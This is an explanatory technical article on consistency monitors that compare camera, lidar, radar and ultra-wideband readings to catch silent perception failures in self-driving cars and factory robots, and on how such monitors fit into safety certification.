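# Checking Sensors Against Each Other: Consistency Monitors and the Safety Certification of Learning-Enabled Systems

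## What does it mean to monitor whether sensors agree?

A consistency monitor checks, while a machine runs, whether its sensors agree about the machine's surroundings. Cars, aircraft and factory robots increasingly depend on software trained on examples rather than written line by line, and such software can be wrong without giving any sign of it. A second sensor that works on a different physical principle provides an outside check. If the two sensors disagree too much, the monitor raises an alarm and the machine switches to a fallback, a simpler or more cautious behaviour such as slowing down or stopping.

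Suppose a car approaches a crossing with the sun low ahead of it. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, reports a pedestrian 20 metres away, but the camera reports an empty road. The camera's software may have missed a person in the glare, or the lidar's software may have mistaken spray for a person. At least one of the reports must be wrong, and the car can act on that before anyone knows which.

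Disagreements like this are not rare. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-only detector with a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Both detectors found 28.4% of the pedestrians marked in the recordings, only the lidar detector found another 20.8%, only the camera detector found another 13.7%, and neither found the remaining 37.1%.

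Those figures cover all distances, but detection gets much worse farther from the car. Among objects of all kinds, 5.2% of those within 10 metres were missed by both detectors, compared with 58.3% of those beyond 50 metres. The figures also depend on the software. With a weaker camera detector, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found fell to 6.4%. The scoring is also strict about position. A detection counts only if its footprint on the ground overlaps the true one by more than 30% (shared area divided by combined area), so for a person-sized box 70 centimetres square, an error of about 38 centimetres along one side is enough to make it a miss. The camera detector probably found some of the "lidar only" pedestrians too, but placed them slightly out of position.

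### Wrong without an error signal

A learning-enabled system is a machine in which at least one safety-relevant function depends on a component trained on data. Usually that function is perception, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. The description is often a list of objects, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, each with a position, a size and a class. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples, so nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like.

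This is also why the network's confidence is a poor warning signal. A typical classifier computes a score for each class it was trained on, then rescales the scores to add up to one. The results look like probabilities, but they only rank the known classes against each other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. It may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence because the dog happens to share the features that separate trucks from cars.

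Overlooked objects are worse in that they give other software no low confidence score to react to. A detector discards candidates below some confidence threshold, so a pedestrian it overlooks has no entry in the object list.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the term "silent failure" for a confident wrong output with no crash, exception or error code. Yang and Wang tested a camera-based pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They required it to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 scenes with heavy rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the requirement 31 times and gave no internal sign of it. In one scene, the car turned a corner into a low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, though the pedestrian was plainly visible before and after. In two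 others, it confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang built these scenes to provoke failures, so the result does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary driving. In 100 ordinary scenes, the detector was 99% reliable.

### What each sensor measures

Engineers use the word "modality" for a kind of sensing with its own physical principle. The comparison in the crossing example is informative because a camera and a lidar fail under partly different conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes these conditions for the three main sensors of self-driving cars.

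A camera records light from the scene. It has fine resolution and captures colour and texture, which makes it the best sensor for identifying objects. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer that from geometry. Darkness, glare, fog, condensation and raindrops on the lens degrade the image.

A lidar sends out laser light and measures how long the reflection takes to return (or how its frequency has shifted). It produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, but fog, rain and snow scatter the beam, dirt on the window blocks it, and very dark surfaces reflect little of it. The points also thin out with distance, which affects the detection of small objects most. In Cao and colleagues' data, 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

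Radar does something similar with radio waves a few millimetres long, and it measures speed as well as distance and direction. Darkness hardly affects it, and bad weather affects it much less than the other two. However, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion techniques, notes that radar's resolution is too coarse for detailed classification. Radar waves also bounce between reflective surfaces, which can make "ghost" objects appear where there is nothing.

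Unlike the other sensors, radio positioning locates a device rather than the objects in view. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals. *GPS Accuracy*, a US government page, reports that smartphones are accurate to within about 4.9 metres under open sky, and less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees. Among tall buildings, the main sources of error are reflected signals and signals without a direct path to the satellite, according to the survey *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026). Ultra-wideband radio is a short-range alternative in which fixed or vehicle-mounted units measure the distance to a tag that a person carries.

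*Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (Varughese, Gorospe et al., 2026) compares ultra-wideband with smartphone location, using a small robot driven outdoors past a pedestrian's position. The typical ultra-wideband error was 0.2 to 0.3 metres in the open. Near a building it was 0.4 to 0.5 metres in three of four runs and almost 2 metres in the fourth, when a person stood in the direct path. The smartphone's location was off by 17 to 21 metres in the same place. Neither technology can locate a pedestrian who carries no device.

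Glare that washes out a camera image doesn't affect lidar, so comparing the two is a good way to detect the effects of glare. Fog degrades both at once, which makes the comparison less useful. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause makes two supposedly independent channels fail together. In fog, radar is a better sensor to compare against.

### Fusion, consistency and familiarity

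Most machines with several sensors already combine them, and it is easy to assume that combining includes checking. It mostly doesn't. Fusion merges the data of several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. In the simplest version, two sensors measure the same distance as $x_1$ and $x_2$, with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ that engineers have assumed beforehand. The fused distance weights each measurement by its assumed precision:

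$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lidar puts a pedestrian at 20 metres and the camera puts the same pedestrian at 26, and that the assumed error is half a metre for each. The fused estimate is 23 metres, where neither sensor places anyone, with a typical error of 0.35 metres. Because the second formula does not contain $x_1$ or $x_2$, the typical error would be the same if both sensors had reported exactly 23. The output therefore does not show the six-metre gap, which is more than eight times the typical difference that errors of half a metre would produce.

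Practical filters often include a gate that rejects measurements too far from the expected value, which is a small consistency check. But Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, point out that conventional fusion filters still rest on assumptions about each sensor's errors and typically make no allowance for a sensor that fails, or whose errors change, after deployment. Newer systems fuse inside a neural network, where learned weights determine how much each sensor counts at each location, and Cao and colleagues object that nobody can query those weights before deployment. Possenti and colleagues grant that modern fusion successfully masks a degraded sensor, but it does not identify which sensor is degraded. Masking keeps the car driving, as fusion is meant to, but it also removes the evidence needed to judge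 whether perception can still be trusted.

A consistency monitor uses that evidence. Before or alongside fusion, it tests whether the sensors' separate readings match to within a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. It reports whether the readings agree and does not produce a better estimate of the pedestrian's position. The right tolerance depends on the sensors. In their simulated factory, Balakrishnan and colleagues allowed a difference of 5 centimetres between readings from a camera and ultra-wideband tags, much smaller than the errors that Varughese and colleagues later measured with real ultra-wideband radios outdoors.

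An out-of-distribution detector needs only one sensor. It is meant to test whether the current input resembles the network's training data, since networks are expected to do badly on unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues argue that the common methods instead measure whether the network's internal features are unusual or its answer is uncertain. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard feature-based detector scored only 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is guessing, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

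Even a perfect familiarity test would not replace a comparison between sensors. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues observe in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) that unfamiliar input is not always dangerous and familiar input is not always safe. At the crossing, the camera may overlook the pedestrian on a street just like thousands in its training data. The familiarity test then raises no alarm, but the consistency monitor does, because the lidar has detected a pedestrian that the camera missed. On a street under unusual snow, both sensors may place the pedestrian correctly, and only the familiarity test raises an alarm. If only one sensor is working, the familiarity test is the only one of the two checks that can run.

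### Why certification does not fit a trained component

Before a car or an aircraft may carry the public, a certification body usually has to decide that it meets safety requirements. This body is either an authority or an organisation that the authority recognises. The manufacturer may present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A system that is safe on dry motorways by day may be useless in a snowstorm, so engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European aviation agency's definition, which gives environment, geography and time of day as examples. Perception can still fail inside that domain; for example, a camera can overlook a pedestrian.

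For ordinary safety-critical software, engineers write requirements, break them into smaller ones, write code for each and record the links as evidence. An assessor can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves and the test that covers it. This does not work for a trained detector. There is a requirement to detect pedestrians, but the code mostly multiplies and adds. The weights determine the detector's behaviour, and no single weight serves an identifiable requirement. The code would easily pass review, but it runs much the same instructions for every image, so a handful of images can execute nearly all of it without revealing anything about which pedestrians the detector misses.

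Ferreira and colleagues list four obstacles: trained components lack a well-defined specification, their predictions are hard to trace, the space of possible inputs is too large to validate completely, and the networks are overconfident. Ordinary test results only partly overcome these obstacles. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explained in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that developers usually split one dataset into training and test samples, so a good test score measures performance on similar data, not on whatever a robot meets later. That year, the industry body SAE International also addressed the problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which examined whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

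Engineers have long handled parts they could not fully trust by installing more than one and comparing them. From the late 1960s, computer scientists worked out how processors could test each other and when the results would identify the faulty ones. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), Antonante, Spivak and Carlone applied this theory to perception, where modules produce different kinds of output at different rates. A year later, Rahman and colleagues listed the detection of inconsistencies, including those between sensors, as one of three trends in run-time monitoring. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures opened a programme with a planned $20 million over two years. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, asked for better monitoring during deployment, on the grounds that a fixed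 test set gives only limited assurance. NSF gave the first $10.9 million to 11 projects, including one on continuous monitoring of robots and one on detecting unfamiliar data.

A monitor is attractive for certification because its task is simple. Ferreira and colleagues name simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, because simple components can be made highly reliable. A program that compares two object lists can be ordinary code, and developers can trace every line to a written requirement. A hypothetical requirement might read, "raise an alarm if a lidar object within 30 metres has had no camera counterpart for half a second". The manufacturer then has to show that when the camera's network overlooks a pedestrian, an alarm comes in time and the fallback is safe, rather than that the network never overlooks one.

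That claim is narrower but still substantial. The comparison may be simple, but the systems it compares are not, because complex vision tasks, as Dario and colleagues note, have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. In the test vehicle of *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a camera network classified a poster as a truck and a lidar network did not. This disagreement exposed the error, but both networks were trained. The argument therefore depends on two error rates that can't be determined by reading the monitor's code. One is the rate of missed detections, where the monitor raises no alarm about a dangerous perception error, as would happen if both networks failed to detect the same pedestrian. The other is the rate of false alarms, which stop the car when its perception was good enough to keep driving.

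## How does a monitor decide that two sensors disagree?

A monitor may be required to raise an alarm if a lidar object has had no camera counterpart for half a second. Most of the difficulty is in identifying the counterpart, because a camera delivers pixels and a lidar delivers points, from different places on the vehicle and at different moments. Before comparing them, the monitor has to convert both to the same coordinates, bring them to the same instant, leave out whatever only one sensor could have seen, and work out which detections belong together. It then measures the distance between paired detections, checks it against the tolerance, and applies a rule about how long a difference must last. A mistake in any of these steps can cause an alarm when both sensors are working correctly, or hide a real error.

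### The same place at the same time

Every sensor reports positions relative to itself, so the monitor has to know where each one sits and which way it points. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, the engineers calibrated every sensor on the test car relative to the centre of the rear axle. Such calibrations drift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists temperature changes, mechanical wear and firmware updates among the causes, and Possenti and colleagues add vibration. After such a shift, each sensor's own data still look normal, and the error appears only when the data are compared.

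Tilt matters most for a camera that infers distance from the point where an object touches the road. If the camera is at height $h$ and the object is at distance $d$ on flat ground, a tilt error of $\delta$ radians shifts the estimated distance by about $d^2\delta/h$. For a camera 1.5 metres up and a pedestrian 40 metres away, an error of a thousandth of a radian (0.06 degrees) shifts the estimate by more than a metre. A sideways turn of the same size shifts the object's estimated position by only about 10 centimetres at 100 metres, although the textbook gives a metre "at long range" for this case too.

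Timing errors cause position errors when anything moves. *Boxi* (2025), on the design of sensor systems for robots, gives the position error as the speed multiplied by the timing error. Rotation causes larger errors. If a robot turns at 200 degrees per second, a timestamp error of one millisecond displaces a point 25 metres away by 8.7 centimetres.

The monitor therefore needs to know when each measurement was taken, not when the data arrived. In an example from the textbook, a radar packet arrives 30 milliseconds after the measurement. For a car closing on an obstacle at 20 metres per second, confusing the two times would shift the obstacle's estimated position by 60 centimetres. Even using the time stamps correctly may not be enough, because manufacturers define them differently. *Development and Validation of an Integrated LiDAR-Camera System for Real-Time Monitoring* (2026) describes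 a system in an underground mine that paired a lidar that stamped the start of each scan with a camera that stamped the start of each exposure. The two clocks also ran independently. The engineers used movements that both sensors had recorded to find an offset of about 32 milliseconds, which they reduced to less than 3.

Many systems then pair each lidar scan with the camera frame whose time stamp is closest. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a collection of recorded drives, shows that this is too crude for a rotating lidar, which measures each direction at a slightly different time. At ten rotations per second, the first and last points of a scan are almost 100 milliseconds apart, and a car in city traffic covers more than a metre in that time. *CATS-V2V* instead pairs only the lidar points within each camera's view with the frame closest to when the lidar measured them, and corrects for motion in between.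 Triggering the sensors in hardware helps, but engineers still have to find the right delay. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) tried several delays and got the best alignment at 30 milliseconds in one evaluation and 65 in another.

### Which detections belong together

Lidar usually reaches farther than a camera and covers a wider angle, so a monitor that compared everything would raise alarms about objects that only one sensor could detect. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* compares only objects inside a "Safe Zone" around the car. It recalculates this zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. It therefore also ignores disagreements about objects that don't matter, such as a parked car two lanes away.

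Most of the other disagreements remain. In the recordings that Cao and colleagues analysed, 31.0% of all objects were found by only one of the two detectors. Within 10 metres of the car, the share was still 23.9%. Their strict rule about position accounts for part of this, but the car could hardly drive if a monitor stopped it at every such disagreement.

The edge of the region creates a further problem. Suppose the region ends at 20 metres, the lidar places a pedestrian at 19.9 metres and the camera places the same pedestrian at 20.1. If the monitor filters each list before comparing them, it drops the pedestrian from the camera's list but not the lidar's, and mistakes a harmless 20-centimetre difference for a missed detection. A sensible monitor accepts a match from the second sensor slightly outside the region. It also has to exclude areas that an obstacle hides from one sensor but not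 the other.

Inside the region, the monitor has to decide which camera object corresponds to which lidar object. The standard method calculates the distance between every pair, discards pairs that are too far apart, and picks the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance. It can still swap two people's matches for a few frames when they cross paths. The one-to-one condition is important because it stops one detection from matching two objects. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier monitor from the same group as *Connected Dependability Cage*. The monitor compared camera and lidar objects by class, distance, width and height, and treated the lists as inconsistent if an object reached a time limit without a match. But the published algorithm marks every pair within the thresholds as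 matched, without checking whether either object already has a match. If two pedestrians stand close together and the camera detects only one, that detection can match both lidar objects, and the monitor can miss the disagreement.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car, with a wooden dummy and a toy traffic light. The monitor gave the expected answer in all three scenes, but the scenes could not test time alignment because nothing moved. The camera's network also produced no distances, so the engineers took them from the lidar's point cloud, which meant the monitor's distance check compared the lidar with itself.

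### How large a difference is suspicious

Once the monitor has a pair of positions, it has to judge whether the difference between them is larger than sensor error would explain. That error varies by sensor, direction and range, so a fixed tolerance in metres works poorly. A camera, for example, usually measures a pedestrian's sideways position well but their distance poorly. The classical residual test accounts for this by dividing the squared difference between the positions by its expected size.

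Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the positions that two sensors give for the same object. Their difference $r = z_1 - z_2$ is the residual. Each sensor also has a covariance matrix, $P_1$ or $P_2$, which contains the expected squared error in each direction and the extent to which errors in different directions go together. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the covariance of the difference is the sum, and the test statistic is

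$$d^2 = r^\top (P_1 + P_2)^{-1} r.$$

In one dimension, $d^2 = (x_1 - x_2)^2/(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$. *Data Association Between Perception and V2V Communication Sensors* (2021) uses the square root of $d^2$, the Mahalanobis distance, to match objects that a car's camera detects with cars that report their own position by radio.

If the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends only on the number of dimensions. Engineers can therefore choose the false-alarm rate first and derive the threshold from it, as *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) does for the related test that compares a sensor with a model's prediction. For positions on the ground, which have two dimensions, the formula is short. The probability that $d^2$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ by chance is $e^{-\tau/2}$, so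 for a false-alarm probability $\alpha$ the threshold is

$$\tau = -2\ln\alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ this gives 9.21, the value that *CalibTrack* (2026) uses to match pedestrians between cameras.

To illustrate the scaling with invented numbers, suppose that a camera's typical error is 2 metres in depth and 20 centimetres sideways, and that a lidar's is 10 centimetres in both directions. If the two sensors differ by 2 metres in depth, $d^2$ is $4/4.01$, or about 1, which is normal. If they differ by 1 metre sideways, $d^2$ is $1/0.05 = 20$, and the monitor raises an alarm. A fixed tolerance of 1.5 metres would have flagged the first difference and missed the second.

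The threshold controls false alarms about healthy sensors, but it does not guarantee that the test will detect a fault. If a fault shifts one reading by twice the typical difference between the sensors, a one-dimensional test at the 1% level detects it in only about 28% of comparisons.

The test also depends on accurate covariances, which can't be derived from physics for a neural network. If they are too small, ordinary noise sets off alarms. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends adjusting a network's stated uncertainties on data it was not trained on, until $d^2$ follows the chi-square distribution. If the covariances are too large, the test becomes lenient. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) describes the effect on matching. A very uncertain track has a small scaled distance to almost everything, so it can be wrongly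 matched with a measurement that lies much closer to a precise track. The effect is worse for a monitor, because it will never detect a disagreement involving a sensor whose stated error is large enough.

One remedy is a third answer besides "agree" and "disagree". The method in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) stops declaring new faults when the uncertainty passes a limit and marks the data as temporarily uninformative. A safety monitor must not count that answer as agreement.

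The independence assumption can fail too. If both positions depend on the same map, an error in the map moves both and cancels out of the difference, so the test passes no matter how large the error is.

The residual test also can't show which differences are dangerous, only which are surprising given the sensors' normal errors. *Connected Dependability Cage* instead takes its tolerances from a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how large an error could cause harm. The two approaches can conflict, since a 2-metre depth error may be normal for the camera but large enough for the machine to hit someone. In that case no choice of threshold helps, and the machine needs a better sensor or a lower speed.

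### How long a difference has to last

With a 1% chance of a false alarm per comparison and five comparisons per second, a monitor would raise a false alarm about a single pedestrian every 20 seconds on average. Most monitors therefore wait for more evidence. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* labels a robot "suspect" after a set number of consecutive failed tests and "faulty" after a larger number. Another common rule requires at least $M$ failures in the last $N$ frames, which tolerates an occasional good frame during a fault. *Data Association Between Perception and V2V Communication Sensors* averages the scaled distance over the last $n$ steps.

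Errors in successive frames are not independent, because glare, a reflection or a wrong covariance usually lasts for many frames. Three failures in a row at 1% each therefore happen more often than the once in a million tries that independence would give, and engineers have to measure the actual rate.

The car also keeps moving while the monitor waits. At 50 kilometres per hour, it travels 7 metres in half a second and then needs roughly 16 metres to stop under firm braking, so the region in which the monitor compares objects must be long enough to cover both distances. A rule that waits too long also misses short failures. One that required 15 consecutive failures would not have raised an alarm during the 12 frames in which Yang and Wang's detector lost the pedestrian.

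### A simulated factory

Balakrishnan and colleagues combined most of these steps in a simulated factory where people walk among fixed robot arms. Each arm has a virtual fence, a software-defined boundary, and a controller stops the arm when a worker crosses the fence or is about to. The controller gets each worker's position from two sources. One is an ultra-wideband tag on the worker, which the simulator imitates by adding random noise to the true position, with the amount based on the specifications of commercial systems. The other is SMOKE, a network that estimates the three-dimensional position of objects from a single camera image. The researchers trained it on pictures from the same simulator. Each test run lasts 60 seconds and has five robots and five workers who follow random paths.

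The monitor treats the two sources as consistent at time $t$ if

$$\lVert z_{\text{tag}}(t') - z_{\text{cam}}(t') \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t' \text{ between } t - T \text{ and } t,$$

where the tolerance $\delta$ is 0.05 metres and the window $T$ is 0.5 seconds. The distance is in plain metres, without scaling by covariance. To evaluate the condition, the study's Algorithm 1 collects both sensors' readings from the last half second. It measures the distance between the earliest pair, moves forward in whichever list has the earlier next reading, measures again, and continues until it reaches the end of one list. If every distance is within the tolerance, it returns "true".

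While the sources agree, the robots work normally. When they disagree, the controller takes the last position on which they agreed and assumes that the worker has been walking at the maximum possible speed ever since. It does not try to decide which source is wrong. After $t$ seconds the worker must be somewhere within a circle of radius $v_{\max}t$ around that position, and any robot whose fence the circle reaches has to stop. Suppose the maximum speed is 2 metres per second and the last agreed position was 3 metres from a robot's fence. That robot can continue for 1.5 seconds, and if the sources agree again before then, it doesn't have to stop. If they don't, the circle keeps growing until every robot on the floor has stopped.

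This rule is good for brief disagreements because it reacts in proportion to the danger. It depends on the last agreed position being correct, which the researchers checked statistically on 1,000 simulated runs. It also depends on disagreements being rare, which they probably would not be with these settings.

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted a measure that is robust to outliers, but their rule requires every reading in the window to pass, so one bad reading makes the sensors count as inconsistent for the next half second. Tags report every 20 milliseconds, so each window holds about 25 readings. If the camera were perfect and tag errors were independent, the tag's typical error would have to be about 1.3 centimetres in each direction for 99% of windows to pass. At 2 centimetres, only about a third would pass. The real radios that Varughese and colleagues tested were typically off by ten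 times as much or more.

The same combination of sensors already exists outside simulation. *SafeInLoc*, a demonstrator from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, uses cameras and ultra-wideband tags to set up adjustable safety zones around machines. According to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's description of the project, it aims to merge the two sources into one location, which is fusion rather than a consistency check.

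### Ten tag readings for each camera frame

In the simulated factory, the cameras produce a frame every 200 milliseconds, so there are ten tag readings for each frame. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.28 metres between frames, more than five times the tolerance.

Suppose both sensors are perfect and the monitor compares each tag reading with the latest camera frame. For a person walking at a normal pace, the reading taken 20 milliseconds after the frame differs by 2.8 centimetres and passes. The next one differs by 5.6 centimetres and fails, as does every later reading until a new frame arrives. Every half-second window contains failures, so the monitor reports a permanent disagreement. Only people moving slower than about 0.25 metres per second would pass.

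Algorithm 1, as printed, works this way because it pairs the raw readings. The formal definition avoids the problem by evaluating both signals at the same instant $t'$. The study fills the gaps between readings by constant or linear interpolation, but constant interpolation just holds the last value, which brings the problem back. The printed loop also stops as soon as it reaches the newest camera frame, so it never compares that frame with anything until another one arrives. If only one camera frame falls within the window, perhaps because the camera has stalled, the loop does not run, and with no distances to check, the algorithm returns "true". The software behind the published results may well have handled these cases properly, but an engineer who implemented the printed version would build a monitor that treats a stalled camera as agreement. Aslam and colleagues' monitor similarly counts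 two empty lists as consistent, though its display has a separate colour for data that never arrived.

The monitor interpolates to estimate where one sensor would have placed the worker at the moment of the other's reading, and the error must be well below 5 centimetres. Drawing a straight line between two camera frames is accurate enough, with an error of at most 1.5 centimetres for a worker who slows down at 3 metres per second squared. But the monitor has to wait for the second frame, so its answer can be 200 milliseconds late. Extending the line forward from the last two frames avoids the wait, but the error for the same worker can reach 12 centimetres by the time the next frame arrives. It also more than doubles the camera's random error.

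Interpolating the faster sensor is better. The monitor keeps a short history of tag readings and, for each camera frame, calculates where the tag was at the moment of exposure. The nearest readings are never more than 20 milliseconds apart, so the interpolation error is far below a millimetre in this example. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends the same principle for filters: apply each measurement at the time the sensor took it. The monitor then makes only two or three comparisons per window instead of 25, but this loses little because the other 22 or so contained no new information from the camera.

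An offset between the sensors' clocks also uses up some of the tolerance. At 1.4 metres per second, an offset of 36 milliseconds uses up all 5 centimetres. The uncorrected offset in the mine, 32 milliseconds, would have used up 4.5 centimetres.

### Raw measurements, features or object lists

The factory monitor and both monitors from the *Connected Dependability Cage* group compare finished detections, but a monitor can also compare data at an earlier stage. *RadarXFormer* (2026), a paper on combining radar with cameras, distinguishes three levels of fusion, and the same levels apply to monitoring: the raw data, the features a network calculates from them, and the objects it outputs.

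A monitor can compare raw data, for example by checking a stereo camera's distances against a lidar's, point by point. This comparison uses no trained detector, so a network can't mask a lidar fault. But it only works where two sensors measure the same quantity, which a single camera and a lidar hardly do. Small errors in calibration and timing also do the most damage at this level, as *RadarXFormer* notes for fusion. Most importantly here, comparing raw data does not test perception. If a pedestrian is clearly visible in both the pixels and the points but the camera's network misses them, the raw data still agree.

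Comparing object lists does expose that kind of mistake. It also takes little computing power, and because the lists' contents have physical units, engineers can write a tolerance in metres and trace it to a hazard. But each detector has already discarded its low-confidence detections. When both detectors miss an object, as Cao and colleagues' detectors sometimes did at close range, neither list includes it, so the monitor finds no disagreement even if the lidar's raw points show an obstacle.

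Features lie in between. Many current networks convert each sensor's data into a grid of the surroundings seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and attach a list of numbers to each cell. Most of these numbers have no unit or fixed meaning, so nobody can say how large a difference between them would be dangerous, and retraining the network changes what they stand for. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests the more practical option of comparing occupancy, an estimate of whether each cell contains something. Occupancy means the same thing for camera and radar, and the network can estimate it without identifying the object. The suggestion is part of a proposed design for adaptive fusion. As with any comparison of two sources, a disagreement does not always show which sensor is responsible.

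A monitor that compares object lists could add a second check for unexplained lidar points in the car's path, which would cover some of what the lists leave out.

### When there are no separate lists

All this requires each sensor to have its own output. Networks that fuse the sensors early produce only a single object list, so an outside monitor can't detect a disagreement between them. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, measured the effect of such a disagreement at the robotaxi company Zoox. Their network extracts features from camera, lidar and radar separately and merges them before it detects anything. With all data up to date, it found 37.6% of the pedestrians in a difficult private test set. It found only 5.7% when the camera images were 100 milliseconds old, but 37.5% when the researchers removed the camera data completely.

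Outdated images were therefore much worse than no images. The network had learned to rely on pixels and lidar points lining up, and when they didn't, most pedestrians disappeared from its output without warning. Training with a small share of deliberately delayed data raised the figure for old images to 34.4%. This training repairs that fault, and checking the age of each image would also catch it, but neither detects a camera that delivers misleading images on time.

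To restore a real comparison, engineers can run separate single-sensor detectors next to the fused network, though this takes extra computing power. The monitor must then also compare the fused list with the separate ones, because the car steers by the fused list. The Zoox result suggests an option that takes less computing power. Fan and colleagues trained their network to cope with missing sensors, so engineers could run it once without the camera and once without the lidar, then compare the two lists. Fan and colleagues did not try this, and their network got much worse without lidar. Both runs would also share most of their trained weights, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

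*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the separation into the network itself. Each sensor gets its own independent encoder, the part of a network that turns raw data into features. All the encoders translate into one shared set of features. The next stage merges these features, and further components use them to derive objects or driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder keeps supplying usable features. Kirchner and colleagues compare this design to the redundant channels that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, accepts as a way of meeting strict requirements. They compare the merging step to the voting between channels in traditional safety systems.

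Comparing the merging step to a voter overstates their similarity. A voter follows a rule that an assessor can inspect, and it can report that the channels differ. The merging step only weights the features by learned criteria and raises no alarm. Independent encoders would still help a monitor, because engineers could attach a small output to each one, such as an occupancy grid, and compare those outputs before the merge. Kirchner and colleagues do not propose this check.

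The proposal is also a concept without experiments, and it leaves the central tasks to future work: proving that the encoders are independent, monitoring the merging step, and showing that the system keeps working when a sensor fails. The sketched implementation even seems to give up the encoders' independence. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, aligns the two, and feeds the combined data into a single standard encoder. A miscalibrated lidar would then corrupt the shared input before there were two results to compare.

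## How can a monitor tell which sensor is wrong?

When a camera and a lidar disagree about a pedestrian, the monitor can detect that something is wrong but not what. Engineers call finding that a fault exists "fault detection" and finding its source "fault identification". Detection is enough for the controller in Balakrishnan and colleagues' simulated factory, which stops the robots whichever source is at fault. Identification gives a machine more options. For example, a car whose camera is identified as faulty could carry on slowly with lidar and radar instead of stopping in the road. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, add that designers can use identification to see which component fails most often, and regulators can use it to trace what led to an accident.

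A single comparison can't show which sensor is wrong. At the crossing, the comparison would fail in the same way if glare blinded the camera, if spray corrupted the lidar's readings, or if the comparison itself contained a mistake, such as a wrong time stamp. Repeating the comparison rarely helps, because such causes usually last for many frames. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* has only two lists of objects to compare, one from the camera and one from the lidar on a Volkswagen ID.3. It flags the inconsistency and records the scene, which the engineers later use to retrain the network.

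### Trusting the better sensor

One way to resolve a disagreement between sensors is to decide in advance which one to trust. Possenti and colleagues describe a method by Jin and colleagues that uses radar to diagnose the camera and the lidar. The method assumes the radar is faultless, so it doesn't work if the radar fails.

Judging by the recordings that Cao and colleagues analysed, a fixed ranking would often be right. When only one of their two detectors found an object, it was the lidar detector 72% of the time. But the figure was 89% for trucks and 46% for traffic cones, so the camera was slightly more likely to be right about a cone. The lidar's advantage was also larger behind the car than in front of it, probably because the rear camera has a wider-angle lens.

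Cao and colleagues therefore derived rules that combine several conditions. One rule is to trust the camera if fewer than five lidar points fall on a cone or a pedestrian. In the data behind this rule, the camera alone had found the object in 54 to 67% of cases. Cao and colleagues recommend using the rule to favor the camera slightly, not to switch to it entirely.

These figures have a more serious limitation for a monitor because every object in the analysis really existed, so the camera was always right when it alone detected something. On the road, an object that only the camera reports may not exist. Cao and colleagues did not measure how often each detector reports objects that aren't there, and without that number nobody can tell which sensor is right.

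### Voting among three sensors

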